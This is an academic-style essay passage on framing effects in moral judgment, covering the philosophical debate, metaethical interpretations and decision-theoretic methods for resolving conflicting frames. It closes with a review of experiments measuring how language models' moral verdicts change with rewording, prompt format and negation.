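May defends moral knowledge against this kind of argument at greater length in a book, which he summarizes in *Précis of Regard for Reason in the Moral Mind* (2019). McDonald, Yin and colleagues reply in *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?* (2019). They dispute his estimate that framing affects only a minority of moral judgments, and only slightly. They also argue that framing would be a problem even if he were right.

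One reason to agree with Kumar and May is that a minor influence can determine the verdict when the main considerations are evenly balanced. A kitchen scale that is off by two grams is accurate enough to weigh flour, but not to tell which of two nearly identical coins is heavier. Similarly, in hard moral cases, good reasons may account for most of what people think while the frame determines which side they take. Kumar and May's restricted class therefore includes many of the cases in which people most need to know whether they can trust their judgment.

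The other reason is that the acceptable amount of error depends on what is at stake. In their meta-analysis, McDonald and colleagues write that a level of unreliability may be tolerable when mistakes do little harm, but not when they could break apart families or societies. Demaree-Cotton reports a reviewer's similar suggestion that moral beliefs may need to meet a higher standard because they are so important. She replies that Sinnott-Armstrong would have to argue for such a standard, which he has declined to do.

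People outside experiments may also encounter several frames at once. If each of three frames independently had a 20% chance of determining a judgment, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. Demaree-Cotton considers this worry but knows of no research on how frames combine. Frames might reinforce each other, cancel out or mostly affect the same people, so the 49% is only an illustration.

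Demaree-Cotton challenges the assumption that a belief is badly formed whenever it depends on something irrelevant in *Analyzing debunking arguments in moral psychology*, a later commentary on May's book. She argues that it matters how the irrelevant factor influences the belief. For example, the order of two trolley cases is irrelevant in itself, but reading one case might help people notice something important about the next. *Framing Effects* similarly suggests that Judith Jarvis Thomson, the philosopher who developed the method of comparing such cases, might see some order effects as evidence that her method works, because comparing the cases has brought out a morally relevant difference.

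If reading the cases in one order helps people notice an important feature, that could justify their verdict, but it wouldn't justify the opposite verdict of people who read the cases in the other order and missed it. If there is a single right answer, at least one of the two verdicts is wrong. Defenders of order effects would also need to show which order helps people see the case more clearly, and they can't tell this from the verdicts alone.

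### Changes in the strength of an intuition

Counting reversals leaves out people who keep their verdict but become more or less sure of it. Andow argues that these shifts in confidence can matter even if Demaree-Cotton is right about how often verdicts change, because philosophers weigh intuitions against each other.

He gives the example of John and Jane, who both think that it is wrong to claim benefits without being legally entitled to them and that the state should help people with certain disabilities. John feels strongly about the first claim and only weakly about the second, while Jane feels the reverse. Despite agreeing on both claims, they would probably design very different benefits systems. If a frame could turn John's pattern of intuitions into Jane's, it could change his conclusions about policy even though he still accepted both claims.

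A temporary change in intuitions could have lasting effects. Andow imagines a student who always attends a class on climate change just after one on reproductive ethics, and whose intuitions about future generations are weaker as a result. She might dismiss an argument she would otherwise have pursued in graduate school. Similarly, if an influential paper describes a case so that one side seems a little more plausible, a whole field might take that side more seriously than it deserves.

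There is limited experimental evidence that framing can change only the strength of people's moral judgments. Andow cites several trolley experiments, but in most of them the average rating crossed the midpoint of the scale, so the frame also changed which side people were on. His clearest example is a case where someone can stop the trolley by opening a trapdoor. In a small experiment by Wiegmann and colleagues, the average rating of this case on a scale from 1 to 6 was 3.24 when the most acceptable case came first and 2.12 when the least acceptable case did. Both ratings are below the midpoint of 3.5, but the first suggests that people were almost undecided.

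Andow also questions the idea that strong intuitions are safe because frames rarely reverse them. If a frame moved every rating by one point, only those near the midpoint would cross it. Strong intuitions would appear stable in a count of reversals even though they had moved just as far. He proposes that philosophers rely on an intuition's direction and ignore its strength, but doubts that they could do this fully, since people often weigh intuitions without noticing. The remedy would also discard useful information if strong intuitions are more likely to be true.

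### If there is one moral truth

For a moral realist, a lie to a friend either is or isn't worse than the same lie to a stranger, and the order of the stories can't change which. Someone whose answer depends on the order would therefore believe something false in one of the two orders. This gives realists a reason to want consistent judgments.

But consistency isn't enough to make a judgment true. As Kumar and May point out, the requirement to treat like cases alike doesn't determine which verdict to give up, and people can also satisfy it by giving up both. Becoming consistent could even increase the number of errors. Suppose that lying to a friend is worse, and that the 22% of people who would flip all resolve the conflict by deciding that it isn't. The share of them giving the wrong answer would rise from about half, or 11% of all participants, to all of them, or 22%.

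A realist can therefore think that someone who flips does better than someone who is consistently wrong, at least in how often they are right. The flip shows that the person's judgment depends on something unrelated to the truth. This is a reason to investigate further, and realists believe there is a right answer to find.

### If truth depends on the judge or the society

For relativists, what a flip shows depends on whose standard makes a moral claim true. If it is the standard of a society that all the participants belong to, there is one right answer for all of them, and at least 23% of Haidt and Baron's participants were wrong, as realists would also say.

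If each person's own settled standard determines which answer is right for them, two people can disagree without either being wrong, but someone whose answer changes with the order of the stories is wrong in one of the two orders. For example, a person whose values imply that friendship makes a lie worse misapplies those values by denying it after reading the stories in a different order. On this view, at least 11% of the answers are wrong. This assumes that people's standards are definite enough to settle the question and don't change with the frame.

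Kahneman claims that people sometimes have no underlying preference for a frame to distort, which would undermine this assumption. If participants had no settled view about lying to friends, there would be no view for either answer to misrepresent. They could still be inconsistent by their own standard, because almost everyone accepts that the order in which they read two stories doesn't affect how bad a lie is. That standard would rule out giving different verdicts in the two orders, but it wouldn't determine which verdict to give.

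The most permissive form of relativism makes a moral claim true whenever it matches the speaker's attitude at that moment. Someone who says "worse" today and "not worse" tomorrow is then right both times, if both answers are sincere. This removes the error, but it also makes moral error almost impossible for anyone. Kumar and May maintain that any plausible account of moral truth leaves room for error, even if truth is relative or depends on people's responses. Many relativists would agree, and would tie moral truth to the attitudes people would have after learning the facts and thinking carefully.

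### If moral claims express attitudes

Expressivists think that someone who calls a lie wrong is expressing disapproval, much as someone who says "well done" is expressing approval. If so, it is less obvious what is wrong with changing a moral judgment when only the framing changes. Disapproval doesn't describe the world, so it can't be false in the way a belief can. Mixed feelings aren't always irrational either, since a person can be both pleased and sad that a friend is moving abroad.

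Expressivists can reply that moral attitudes resemble plans more than passing moods. They guide what people do and whom they blame, and someone who plans both to report Nick and to leave him alone can't carry out both plans. This explains why holding conflicting verdicts at the same time is a problem. The explanation applies less easily to Haidt and Baron's participants, who each read the stories in only one order. None of them had two conflicting plans, even if some would have made a different plan after reading the stories in the other order.

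The remaining criticism is about how people form their attitudes. According to Demaree-Cotton, Sinnott-Armstrong suggested in 2011 that people who deny that moral judgments are true or false can still call such a process "unacceptable". An expressivist would understand this as another attitude, disapproval of letting blame depend on the order of two stories. Nearly everyone shares that attitude, including people whose own judgments change with the order, so they have reason to object to their own behavior. Someone who sincerely didn't care whether blame depended on the order would have no such reason. Realists would say that this person is still making a mistake, which is probably the most important practical difference between the two views.

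Some expressivists also want to call moral judgments true or correct. McDonald and colleagues allow for this by defining a reliable process as one whose judgments are true or "at least correct in some broad sense", citing the philosopher Simon Blackburn. An expressivist who thinks one attitude toward the lie is correct for everyone can count errors as a realist does, and the minimum is again 23%.

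Error theorists reject people's answers for a different reason, which is that they think there are no moral truths. They would say that everyone who called the lie to a friend morally worse was mistaken, in both orders. They didn't need an experiment to reach that conclusion, so a framing effect adds nothing to it.

### If there is no definite answer

Another possibility is that some moral questions have answers and others don't. "Worse" might be too vague to settle whether a lie to a friend is worse than a lie to a stranger, just as "blue" can be too vague to settle whether a paint between blue and green is blue. If so, the question has no right answer, which is different from having one that nobody can find. It is also different from the two lies being equally bad, because then "not worse" would be the right answer.

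People can be required to answer consistently even when either answer would be acceptable. Someone who calls a borderline paint blue today and green tomorrow hasn't necessarily made a mistake, since both descriptions are acceptable. But it would be a mistake to say that one tin of the paint is blue and another tin of the same paint isn't, because both tins will be on the same side of the line between blue and green wherever we draw it.

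The same reasoning applies to two descriptions of one moral case. If the case is borderline, different people can give different verdicts without error, and so can one person on different days. The flips in a comparison between groups then prove no error, unless people claim that the question has a definite answer and that theirs is right. Someone who sees both descriptions and accepts that they are equivalent must give them the same verdict, but may choose which.

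When people's answers to a question depend on how it is framed, that is only weak evidence that the question has no right answer. People do seem to change their answers more on hard cases, which are also the least likely to have a definite answer. But they also change their answers when there is clearly a right one, as in Tversky and Kahneman's problem about gambling for money.

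## Methods for settling a judgment when frames conflict

Someone whose judgment of a case reverses when the frame changes still has to settle on a verdict, whether or not there is a moral fact to get right. Philosophers and economists have proposed several procedures for doing this. The economists meant theirs for people's choices about their own lives, so those procedures need some adapting before they apply to moral verdicts.

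### Reflective equilibrium

The best-known method is reflective equilibrium, which the philosopher John Rawls proposed in *A Theory of Justice*. A person begins with judgments about particular cases and with principles that seem to govern them. Where a principle conflicts with a judgment, the person revises one or the other, and repeats this until they reach equilibrium. As Voorhoeve explains, this happens when their principles and judgments are consistent and some of them support or explain others.

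Suppose someone chooses the sure program in one version of the disease problem and the gamble in the other. They also believe that wording shouldn't matter, so they have to give up one of the choices. If on reflection they think it wrong to risk saving nobody, they will keep the sure program.

A moral realist would treat the result of reflective equilibrium as evidence about a moral fact that exists independently of the method. Someone who denies that there are such facts could instead use the method to define correctness. On this view, the correct verdict is the one that would survive in reflective equilibrium, and a frame misleads people when it produces a verdict that wouldn't.

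This definition gives a single answer only if people reach the same judgments whichever frame they start from, and the trolley problem shows how they might not. Suppose Ana first reads about diverting the trolley and finds it acceptable. She then reads about pushing the man, finds it unacceptable, and explains the difference by the doctrine of double effect. Ben reads about pushing first and condemns it. When he then reads about diverting the trolley, it seems to him the same trade of one life for five, so he condemns that too. He concludes that it makes no difference whether a death is a means or a side effect. Both now have principles that fit all their judgments, so neither has any reason to revise.

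Some philosophers may do what Ana and Ben do. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's 2012 experiment, philosophers were more likely to endorse the doctrine of double effect if they had read the side-effect cases first. *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement of the Famous "Doctrine of the Double Effect"* (Schwitzgebel, 2012) describes a much larger difference when two pairs of cases, one about trolleys and one about moral luck, came in matching orders. When both orders encouraged philosophers to distinguish between the cases, 70% endorsed the doctrine, compared with 28% when both encouraged them to treat the cases alike. Among those with a PhD and a specialization or competence in ethics, the figures were 62% and 29%. All of these philosophers had read every case before answering, so they differed only in reading order.

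Schwitzgebel concluded that in cases like these, philosophical skill is largely skill at finding principles to rationalize judgments that have other causes. Jeremy Pierce, commenting on the post, objected that this makes the proper method of ethics sound like a fallacy. If moral knowledge starts from particular cases, philosophers are supposed to look for principles that fit their verdicts. Schwitzgebel replied that a principle reached this way could still be true, but that a consistent commitment to principles can't be producing the verdicts if endorsement depends so heavily on factors the philosophers themselves would reject. Both may be right, and that is a problem for the method, because the participants carried the influence of the order into their principles by adjusting those principles to their judgments, as the method recommends.

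How much weight this deserves depends on whether the result is real, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman's 2015 experiment failed to reproduce it. Their results were precise enough to rule out an effect as large as the original. However, only 66 philosophers took part under conditions close to those of the first study. The experiment also left out the moral luck cases, so it did not retest the gap between 70% and 28%.

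Both experiments also lasted minutes, while philosophers may adjust their principles over decades. Mike Otsuka, another commenter, suggested that the order in which people meet the cases could matter over decades too. Philosophers first met the looping trolley case in discussions that began with the ordinary switch, and most came to think diverting the trolley was permissible. Otsuka showed undergraduates a footbridge case and then a looping version of it before they had heard of the switch, and most of those who gave an opinion thought it impermissible to kill the one person in either case. But Schwitzgebel and Cushman's preliminary look at published papers on the trolley problem found no strong relationship between the order in which authors present the cases and the views they defend.

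A defender of reflective equilibrium can say that Ana and Ben stopped too early, because a full equilibrium would take account of everything relevant, including the psychology of order effects. A third commenter, Aaron Maltais, proposed telling philosophers about these effects and letting them reconsider. Schwitzgebel didn't know what would happen. The information might weaken the effect, or it might make people want more strongly to be consistent with their first answer and so enlarge it. He added that even stable answers might not track the moral truth. That possibility is a problem for realists, but not for someone who uses equilibrium to define correctness. That person would be satisfied if Ana and Ben converged, but has no way to choose between them if they don't.

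People can also start from different convictions for reasons unrelated to framing. Someone raised to believe that one caste matters less than another could build a consistent set of principles around that belief. We could call the resulting verdicts correct for that person, which few people would accept, or exclude the belief from the start, which requires a standard the method doesn't provide.

Kahneman doubted that most people could reach equilibrium. He told Voorhoeve that some intuitions take the form of a sensible rule, and that people easily abandon others when they conflict with such a rule. But a third kind, such as the revulsion at pushing the man, fits no sensible rule and still won't go away. He thought people should look for coherence even though they should expect to fail.

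### Showing people both frames

A simpler method is to show people both descriptions and ask for one verdict, which doesn't require them to have any principles. Kahneman gave Voorhoeve an example in which this would help. The psychologists Dale Miller and Cathy McFarland asked people how much compensation to award a man who was shot in the arm during a robbery. Some read that he was in his regular store, and others that he had gone to a different store because his usual one was closed. The second story is more poignant, because it is easier to imagine the man escaping harm, and its median award was $100,000 higher. Yet people don't consider poignancy a good reason to award more. Kahneman thought that anyone who saw the two stories side by side would find the choice of store irrelevant and award the same amount in both. But they still wouldn't know from the comparison whether to raise the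 lower award or reduce the higher one.

Researchers know more about whether people revise their judgments than about which way they revise them. In *Fallible but improvable*, people resolved more of their inconsistencies when they saw both cases on one screen, but this doesn't show which of the two answers they kept. In Schwitzgebel's account of the trolley experiments, condemnation of pushing carries over to the switch, but approval of the switch mostly doesn't carry over to pushing, perhaps because the intuition about pushing is stronger. If the stronger intuition generally wins, showing people both cases together will often produce a definite verdict, but that verdict will be reliable only if stronger intuitions are more often right.

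In the problems about lives saved and lost, the second answers moved toward an even split. This could happen without anyone weighing one frame against the other, even though it looks like a compromise between them. Suppose half of the philosophers repeated their first choice on the opposite version, while the other half answered as if they were starting afresh. The share choosing the gamble in the second problem would then be about 56%, halfway between the first-problem figures of 79% for "die" and 32% for "save", whichever version came second.

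Showing cases together can also introduce a new influence. Kahneman and three colleagues asked people to set punishments for business fraud. People who saw a case of fraud alone compared it with other frauds, so an especially bad one made them very angry and they punished it heavily. The same case seemed less serious next to a case of bodily injury, because people regard injury as generally worse than fraud. Voorhoeve took this as support for philosophers' habit of comparing cases, since the comparison seems to prevent a mistake. Kahneman partly agreed, because he thought comparison gives people a better chance of a consistent view, though it doesn't always work. But he pointed out that people meet moral problems one at a time, and that a rule based on comparisons may seem pointless to those who live under it. He and his colleagues recommended a compromise, in which the outrage people feel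 about a case in isolation influences the punishment without determining it.

Moral errors are also hard to demonstrate. Kahneman and Tversky told people about Linda, a politically active philosophy graduate, and most judged it more likely that she was a feminist bank teller than that she was a bank teller. This must be wrong, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, and most people accept the correction even if the wrong answer still feels right. Few moral intuitions are as compelling as this one and also as plainly mistaken on reflection.

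Kahneman gave an example of a judgment that he thought people could learn to see as a mistake. In a Canadian survey, people were offended that car insurance costs more in areas with many accidents, because they thought a driver's premium should depend only on how that driver behaves. He reasoned that they also accepted that premiums should reflect the risk of an accident and that the area affects the risk. But someone could understand all of this and still think it unfair to charge a careful driver more for living in a busy neighborhood.

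Kahneman thought the intuition against pushing the man follows a poor rule, which is to avoid direct physical violence against the innocent. Voorhoeve guessed that people would still object to dropping the man through a trapdoor with a lever, and that they were really responding to the use of a person as a means. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's 2015 experiment, the average rating was 5.3 for pushing, 4.5 for the trapdoor and 3.7 for the switch, where 7 is extremely bad and 4 is neutral. Removing the physical contact therefore halved the gap between pushing and the switch. Kahneman and Voorhoeve had each identified something that affects people's judgments, but we can't tell from the ratings which influence is a mistake. Kahneman didn't find Voorhoeve's distinction morally compelling, so the two still disagreed after a long discussion of the cases.

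### Ranking only what every frame supports

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) propose that when some of a person's choices conflict, we evaluate options using only the choices that don't. One option ranks above another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available, whatever the frame and whatever else is on offer. Formally, *x* ranks above *y* if, for every frame *d* and every menu *X* containing both options, *y* is not in *C*(*X*, *d*), the set of options the person is willing to choose from *X* in *d*.

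For example, suppose the disease problem includes a third program that saves 100 people for certain, and someone makes the following choices.

| Programs on offer | Choice when the text counts survivors | Choice when the text counts deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Save 200 for certain, or save 100 for certain | Save 200 | Save 200 |
| Gamble, or save 100 for certain | Gamble | Gamble |
| Save 200 for certain, or gamble | Save 200 | Gamble |
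| All three | Save 200 | Gamble |

The rule ranks both original programs above the new one, because this person never chooses to save only 100 when something else is available. It doesn't rank the original programs against each other, which is different from finding them equally good. If they were exactly equal, raising the number saved for certain from 200 to 205 would make the sure program better, but someone who switches with the wording would probably keep switching even after that change.

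One advantage of the rule is that its rankings never form a cycle. Suppose that *x* ranked above *y*, *y* above *z*, and *z* above *x*. A person offered all three could not choose any of them, because each ranks below another that is available. But they have to choose something, so the three rankings can't all hold. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that any rule that draws finer distinctions must sometimes overrule a choice, by ranking an option the person chose below another that was on offer.

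The rule gives no answer in exactly the cases where people want help. The problem gets worse as researchers test more frames, because a new frame can remove a ranking but never add one. A single badly worded description can block a verdict that every other description supports. People also sometimes reverse a verdict without any change of frame, so if we followed someone for long enough and counted every answer, few of their verdicts on hard cases would survive.

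A health ministry could use a looser rule and accept a moral verdict if a majority supports it in every frame. It would accept that lying to a friend is worse than lying to a stranger, since 88% said so in one order of Haidt and Baron's stories and 66% in the other. It would still have no verdict on the disease programs, because the majority preferred a different program in each frame.

Bernheim and Rangel's reason for never overruling choices is also weaker in ethics. They want to evaluate how well a person's life is going. Many people think adults have special authority over that question in their own case, but nobody has the same authority over how others should be treated. If a person favors their own ethnic group in every frame, the rule would rank the options by that preference.

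### Inferring from people who don't change

Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, try to learn more from the data by separating the people a frame affects from those it doesn't. Their method works even if each person sees only one frame, as in Haidt and Baron's experiment. They assume that each person has a preference that doesn't depend on the frame, that chance (or something equally unrelated to people's views) determines who sees which frame, and that people who would choose the same option in both frames really prefer it. They also assume that the frame never pushes anyone in the opposite direction from the usual one.

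In the car story, if nobody's answer shifts in the opposite direction from the overall trend, 66% of people would say "worse" in both orders, 12% would say "not worse" in both, and 22% would give whichever answer the order favors. Among the 78% whose answer doesn't change, 66/78, or about 85%, would say "worse".

If some people move against the trend, the method wrongly counts them as consistent people, whose answers never change. They are split equally between the two answers, which pulls the estimate toward 50%, so the true share among consistent people would be between 85% and 100%.

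The share of everyone who believes that lying to a friend is worse is 85% only if people who change their answer with the framing have the same underlying views, on average, as people who don't. Goldin and Reck call this condition consistency independence and warn that it is likely to fail in many settings. When they studied enrollment in a company pension plan, they found a strong relationship between how sensitive employees were to the default option and whether they preferred to enroll. In moral cases, too, people who change their answer probably differ from those who don't. They may care less about friendship, or see strong reasons on both sides. If the 22% who change their answer were evenly divided in their underlying views, the share of everyone who believes that lying to a friend is worse would be 66% + 11%, or 77%.

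Without this condition, the data only put limits on the share. If nobody moves against the trend, it is between 66% and 88%, depending on what the 22% really think. If some people do, it could be anywhere from 54% to 100%. Goldin and Reck point out that a majority can even choose one option in each frame while most people prefer the other. Suppose 60% of people call an act wrong in each of two frames, so that there appears to be no framing effect. Perhaps 20% always call it wrong, 40% do so only in the first frame, and 40% only in the second. If everyone who switches actually believes the act is permissible, that is 80% of people.

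To narrow the limits, Goldin and Reck suggest comparing consistent and inconsistent people who are alike in other ways, such as age or education. They also suggest varying something, such as time pressure, that changes how susceptible people are to a frame without changing what they prefer. Encouraging people to reflect did the reverse in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiment. The order effect stayed as large as before, but the number of people who distinguished between the trolley cases changed. This may be hard to avoid in ethics, because anything that helps people think more carefully about a case may also change their minds about it.

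People who doubt that the 22% have any underlying view, as Kahneman did about the disease problem, can stop the calculation at 85%, which counts only people who have an opinion. Goldin and Reck note that if a referendum used two wordings equally often, the people who follow the wording would pull the result toward 50%. With Haidt and Baron's figures, the combined vote would be 77%, short of a required 80%, even though 85% of the people with a stable view were in favor.

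All of these figures are estimates of what people think. To treat the view of the 85% as correct, we must assume that people whose answers resist framing are more likely to be right, or that what most of them believe settles the question. But people can resist framing either because they understand the case or because they are dogmatic.

### Choosing a privileged frame

If one frame is better than the others, we can accept the verdict people give in that frame and ignore the rest. This always produces an answer, but we need a reason to prefer the frame that is independent of whether we like its verdict.

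The best candidate for a reason to trust one frame over the others is that people in the other frames misunderstood the facts. Bernheim and Rangel would exclude choices that people make when they are wrong about their options. In their example, someone chooses one option after hearing both described aloud and the other when part of the description is in writing. If we learn that the room was dark, we should trust the first choice. They also mention American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only to the left, although they know that traffic comes from the right. We can see that these pedestrians are making a mistake without a theory of what makes a life good.

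This reason applies to some moral frames. Readers who take "200 people will be saved" to mean "at least 200" are judging a different program, so it makes sense to prefer a description that prevents that reading. But there can be more than one complete description. DeKay's two descriptions both accounted for all deaths and survivors, yet they led to different choices. A text that used both wordings would still have to put one first.

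It is also unclear when a fuller description is better. A description of a decision about how to distribute a scarce drug could include the patients' names, photographs, incomes and criminal records. Most people would want to leave some of these out because they think the details would distort the verdict. We could ask for a description with all the relevant facts and no others, but people who disagree about the case will often disagree about which facts are relevant.

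It can also be unclear whether vividness distorts a judgment or informs it. Bernheim and Rangel discuss people who choose one thing in advance and another when the moment arrives. Some observers would trust the earlier choice because temptation hasn't yet affected it, while others would trust the later one because people fully appreciate a reward only when it is in front of them. The choices alone can't settle which one to trust. In ethics, a table of expected deaths may protect readers from being swayed by one sympathetic victim, or it may keep them from grasping what a death is.

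Asking people which description they would rather rely on may not settle the conflict. Bernheim and Rangel argue that a choice between choices is just another choice, made under its own particular conditions. The question about descriptions would need a wording, and if the answer varied with that wording, we would need a further question to settle it. Picking the most common frame doesn't help either, because anyone can make a wording more common by inventing more versions of it, and people may understand a case best when it is described in an unusual way.

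People who disagree about a verdict may still agree on a frame if they choose it before they know which side it favors. They could require that the text state both the gains and the losses in every outcome, and that most readers pass a test on the facts it describes. If two texts met these requirements equally well, they could randomly assign each reader one of the texts and publish both results. This would not show that the verdict was right, but it would prevent either side from winning through its choice of wording.

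## How framing changes the moral verdicts of language models

Most methods for settling a conflict between frames depend on knowing how the same person would judge the case under each frame. Researchers can rarely find this out, because people who have judged one version of a case remember it when they read the next. Language models are easier to test because a researcher can show a model one version, then show it the other in a new conversation with no record of the first, and repeat this as often as they like.

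### Measuring the gap between two frames

A language model calculates how probable each possible next word is, and usually picks one partly at random. The same prompt can therefore produce different verdicts on different runs. If a researcher runs the prompt many times, the share of runs that end in a given verdict is an estimate of that verdict's probability. The frame gap is the difference between the probabilities in two frames:

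frame gap = P(verdict | first prompt) − P(verdict | second prompt)

Suppose a model calls an act permissible in 80 of 100 answers to one prompt and in 50 of 100 answers to the other. The frame gap is 30 percentage points. As in the drug survey, we could estimate the gap more precisely by collecting more answers, but we still couldn't determine which prompt distorts the verdict.

Many researchers report flip rates instead, and these need a baseline for models as they do for people. If we take one answer to each prompt in this example, the two will differ 50% of the time. But two answers to the first prompt will differ 32% of the time, and two answers to the second will differ 50% of the time, an average of 41%. The change of frame has added only 9 points to the flip rate, which is the square of the gap (0.3² = 0.09). The same is true of any question with two possible verdicts. If their probabilities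 are *p* and 1 − *p* in one frame and *q* and 1 − *q* in the other, then

[*p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*)] − [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] = (*p* − *q*)²

A gap of 10 points in every case would raise the flip rate by just 1 point, so there can be a small but consistent framing effect even when the flip rate is close to the baseline.

The size of the gap also depends on a setting called temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most probable option. If a model gave a verdict 55% of the time in one frame and 45% in the other, lowering the temperature to zero would make it always give that verdict in the first frame and never in the second. The gap would grow from 10 percentage points to 100, although the model's underlying probabilities had not changed.

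### Everyday conflicts told in different ways

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) reports an experiment with 2,939 posts from the Reddit forum r/AmItheAsshole, where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The posts date from January to March 2025, which made them less likely to be in the training data of the four models tested, which were from 2024 and early 2025. For each post, a model could find the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one at fault, or answer that more information was needed.

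Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rewrote the stories. The surface edits removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail such as the weather, or added an irrelevant sentence. The point-of-view edits either retold the story in the third person, calling the narrator "the main person", or kept the first person but removed the forum's vocabulary and ended by asking "Am I at fault?" Two reviewers checked 100 rewritten stories and agreed that every one preserved the central conflict.

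The researchers compared each new verdict with the model's most common verdict across three runs of the original story. They also used a smaller set of stories to test three changes to how they asked for the verdict. The table shows how often verdicts changed.

| Model | Original repeated three times | Surface edits | Point of view | Explanation before verdict | Instructions moved | No instructions |
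|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% | 21% | 39% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% | 13% | 11% | 53% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% | 27% | 19% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% | 30% | 21% | 69% |
| All four | 8.3% | 7.5% | 24.3% | 22.8% | 22.5% | 55% |

Surface edits probably had a small effect of their own. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that these edits have about as much effect as repeating the original story, but their comparison favors the models. Their baseline counts a story if any of three runs gave a different verdict, while each edited story had only one chance to differ from the usual verdict. If a story has two plausible verdicts, a single extra run would differ from the usual one only a third to two-thirds as often as the baseline suggests, or roughly 3% to 6% of the time. The clearest case is GPT-4.1, which flipped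 on 7.3% of edited stories although its answers varied on only 3.9% of the originals. Some of these flips may have been reasonable, if the deleted sentence mattered.

The point-of-view edits had a much larger effect. In 37.9% of the dilemmas, verdicts stayed the same under the surface edits but changed with the point of view. The point-of-view edits also moved verdicts in a consistent direction, away from blaming one person and toward blaming everyone or no one.

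However, "point of view" is a misleading name for much of this effect, because the results suggest that who tells the story is responsible for only a small part of it. The original posts were already in the first person, so the first-person rewrites mostly changed the style and the closing question. They still flipped 21.3% of verdicts, compared with 27.3% for the third-person rewrites. The researchers also tailored their instructions to the format of each version, so some flips may come from the instructions and not from the story. Whether the narrator's identity is morally irrelevant is a separate question.

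A flip can also be a smaller change than it sounds, such as from blaming the narrator alone to blaming everyone. Across all the rewritten stories, 58% of flips changed whether the model blamed the narrator at all. The figure was 28% for GPT-4.1 and 78% for Qwen2.5, which rarely used the intermediate verdicts. For comparison, when two of the four models judged the same story in the same words, they disagreed 29% of the time on average. Switching models may therefore change the moral advice someone gets about as often as rewriting the story does.

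Verdicts flipped about twice as often on stories where the model's answers had varied a lot when it was given the original repeatedly as on stories where its answers had hardly varied. This fits the idea that a frame has most influence when the reasons on each side are closely balanced. But even GPT-4.1, which almost always repeated its verdict on the same text, changed it for about one in six of the point-of-view edits. A model's consistency on one version of a question is therefore weak evidence that it would give the same answer in another frame.

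Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also added short remarks by the narrator. In one story, a man questions his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea because caffeine makes her anxious. When he ended by asking whether he was in the wrong, three of the four models gave the verdict that nobody was at fault. When he ended with "I don't think I did anything wrong here" instead, three of the four gave verdicts blaming him. If the models simply flattered the user, we would expect the opposite. On average, defenses like this raised the share of verdicts blaming only the narrator by 1.9 points, while adding that other people had criticized the narrator shifted verdicts 4.3 points toward blame. These remarks change more than the framing, because other people's criticism is some evidence about what happened, and a refusal to consider one's own faults may itself be a fault.

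### How the request for a verdict changes it

For the last three columns of the table, the researchers kept the stories the same and changed only the instructions. In the standard version, they asked the model for a verdict and then an explanation. In the first variation, they asked for the explanation first. In the second, they moved the instructions to the system prompt, a separate message that developers use to tell a model how to behave. In the third, they gave the model only the story and used another language model to sort its free-form reply into one of the verdict categories.

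None of these changes adds anything to the story, yet the two that kept the instructions each flipped more than a fifth of verdicts. The share flipped by moving the instructions ranged from 11% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 39% for GPT-4.1, which had been the most consistent model when the prompt stayed the same. Asking for the explanation first flipped 22.8% of verdicts but reduced the share that blamed one person alone only from 71% to 67%. Most of these flips must therefore have canceled out, so comparing only the overall totals would have missed them.

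Without instructions, the models often gave sympathetic practical advice. They blamed only the narrator in 9% of replies, compared with 38% in the standard version, and gave no clear verdict in 21%. They may not have changed their judgment of the narrator, since a person who would pick "you were wrong" from a list might respond more gently to a friend's story and still agree with that verdict. The classification of replies was also imprecise. Two people who classified a sample agreed on the exact category only 66% of the time, though they agreed 89% of the time on whether a reply blamed the narrator at all.

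Van Nuenen and Sachdeva argue that the way a verdict is requested matters more than anything they changed in the stories. Their figures don't establish this, because they tested the changes of format on a smaller set of stories with a different mix of verdicts. In the full set, over half of the original verdicts blamed only the other party, and these were by far the most stable. The smaller set was chosen so that GPT-4.1's verdicts were split equally among the four kinds of blame. It therefore contained a larger share of unstable cases, which would have raised the flip rate for any change. To settle the question, the researchers would need to compare the point-of-view edits and the changes of format on the same stories with the same baseline.

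Format can affect models' answers to moral dilemmas as well as to stories about blame. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers to dilemmas could change when the option labels changed from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier claims about the models' moral preferences could not be upheld, because the presentation of the options had influenced the results. A questionnaire that uses only one format is therefore not enough to establish what a model values.

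### Misreading the word "not"

In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (January 2026), Elkins and Chun examined a smaller change. They gave 16 models 14 dilemmas, each ending with a proposal that the model had to agree or disagree with. In one dilemma, a repairman can't afford surgery that might prevent his daughter's permanent disability, and he has just finished a job in a store that would be easy to rob. In one version, the proposal was that he should rob the store, and in the other, that he should not. Each model answered each version 30 times.

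Someone who agrees with "he should rob the store" ought to disagree with "he should not rob the store." Elkins and Chun therefore counted disagreement with the second proposal as support for the robbery. Average support across all the dilemmas changed as follows.

| Models | Support when asked if someone "should" act | Support when asked if someone "should not" act |
|---|---|---|
| Four small open models (1 to 4 billion parameters) | 24% | 77% |
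| Eight US commercial models | 25% | 34% |
| Four Chinese models | 37% | 21% |

The small models were Llama 3.2, Gemma 3, Granite 3.3 and Phi-4-mini. The commercial ones included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, most of them from the second half of 2025.

The 77% means that the small models agreed with "should not" only 23% of the time, almost exactly as often as they agreed with "should". It does not show that they usually favored the act. They might have been ignoring the word "not", or they might have tended to answer "disagree" whatever the proposal was. Either would differ from framing effects in people, who understand both a description of lives saved and a description of deaths but react to them differently. A model that ignores "not" has judged the opposite proposal, and one that tends to answer "disagree" may not have judged the proposal at all.

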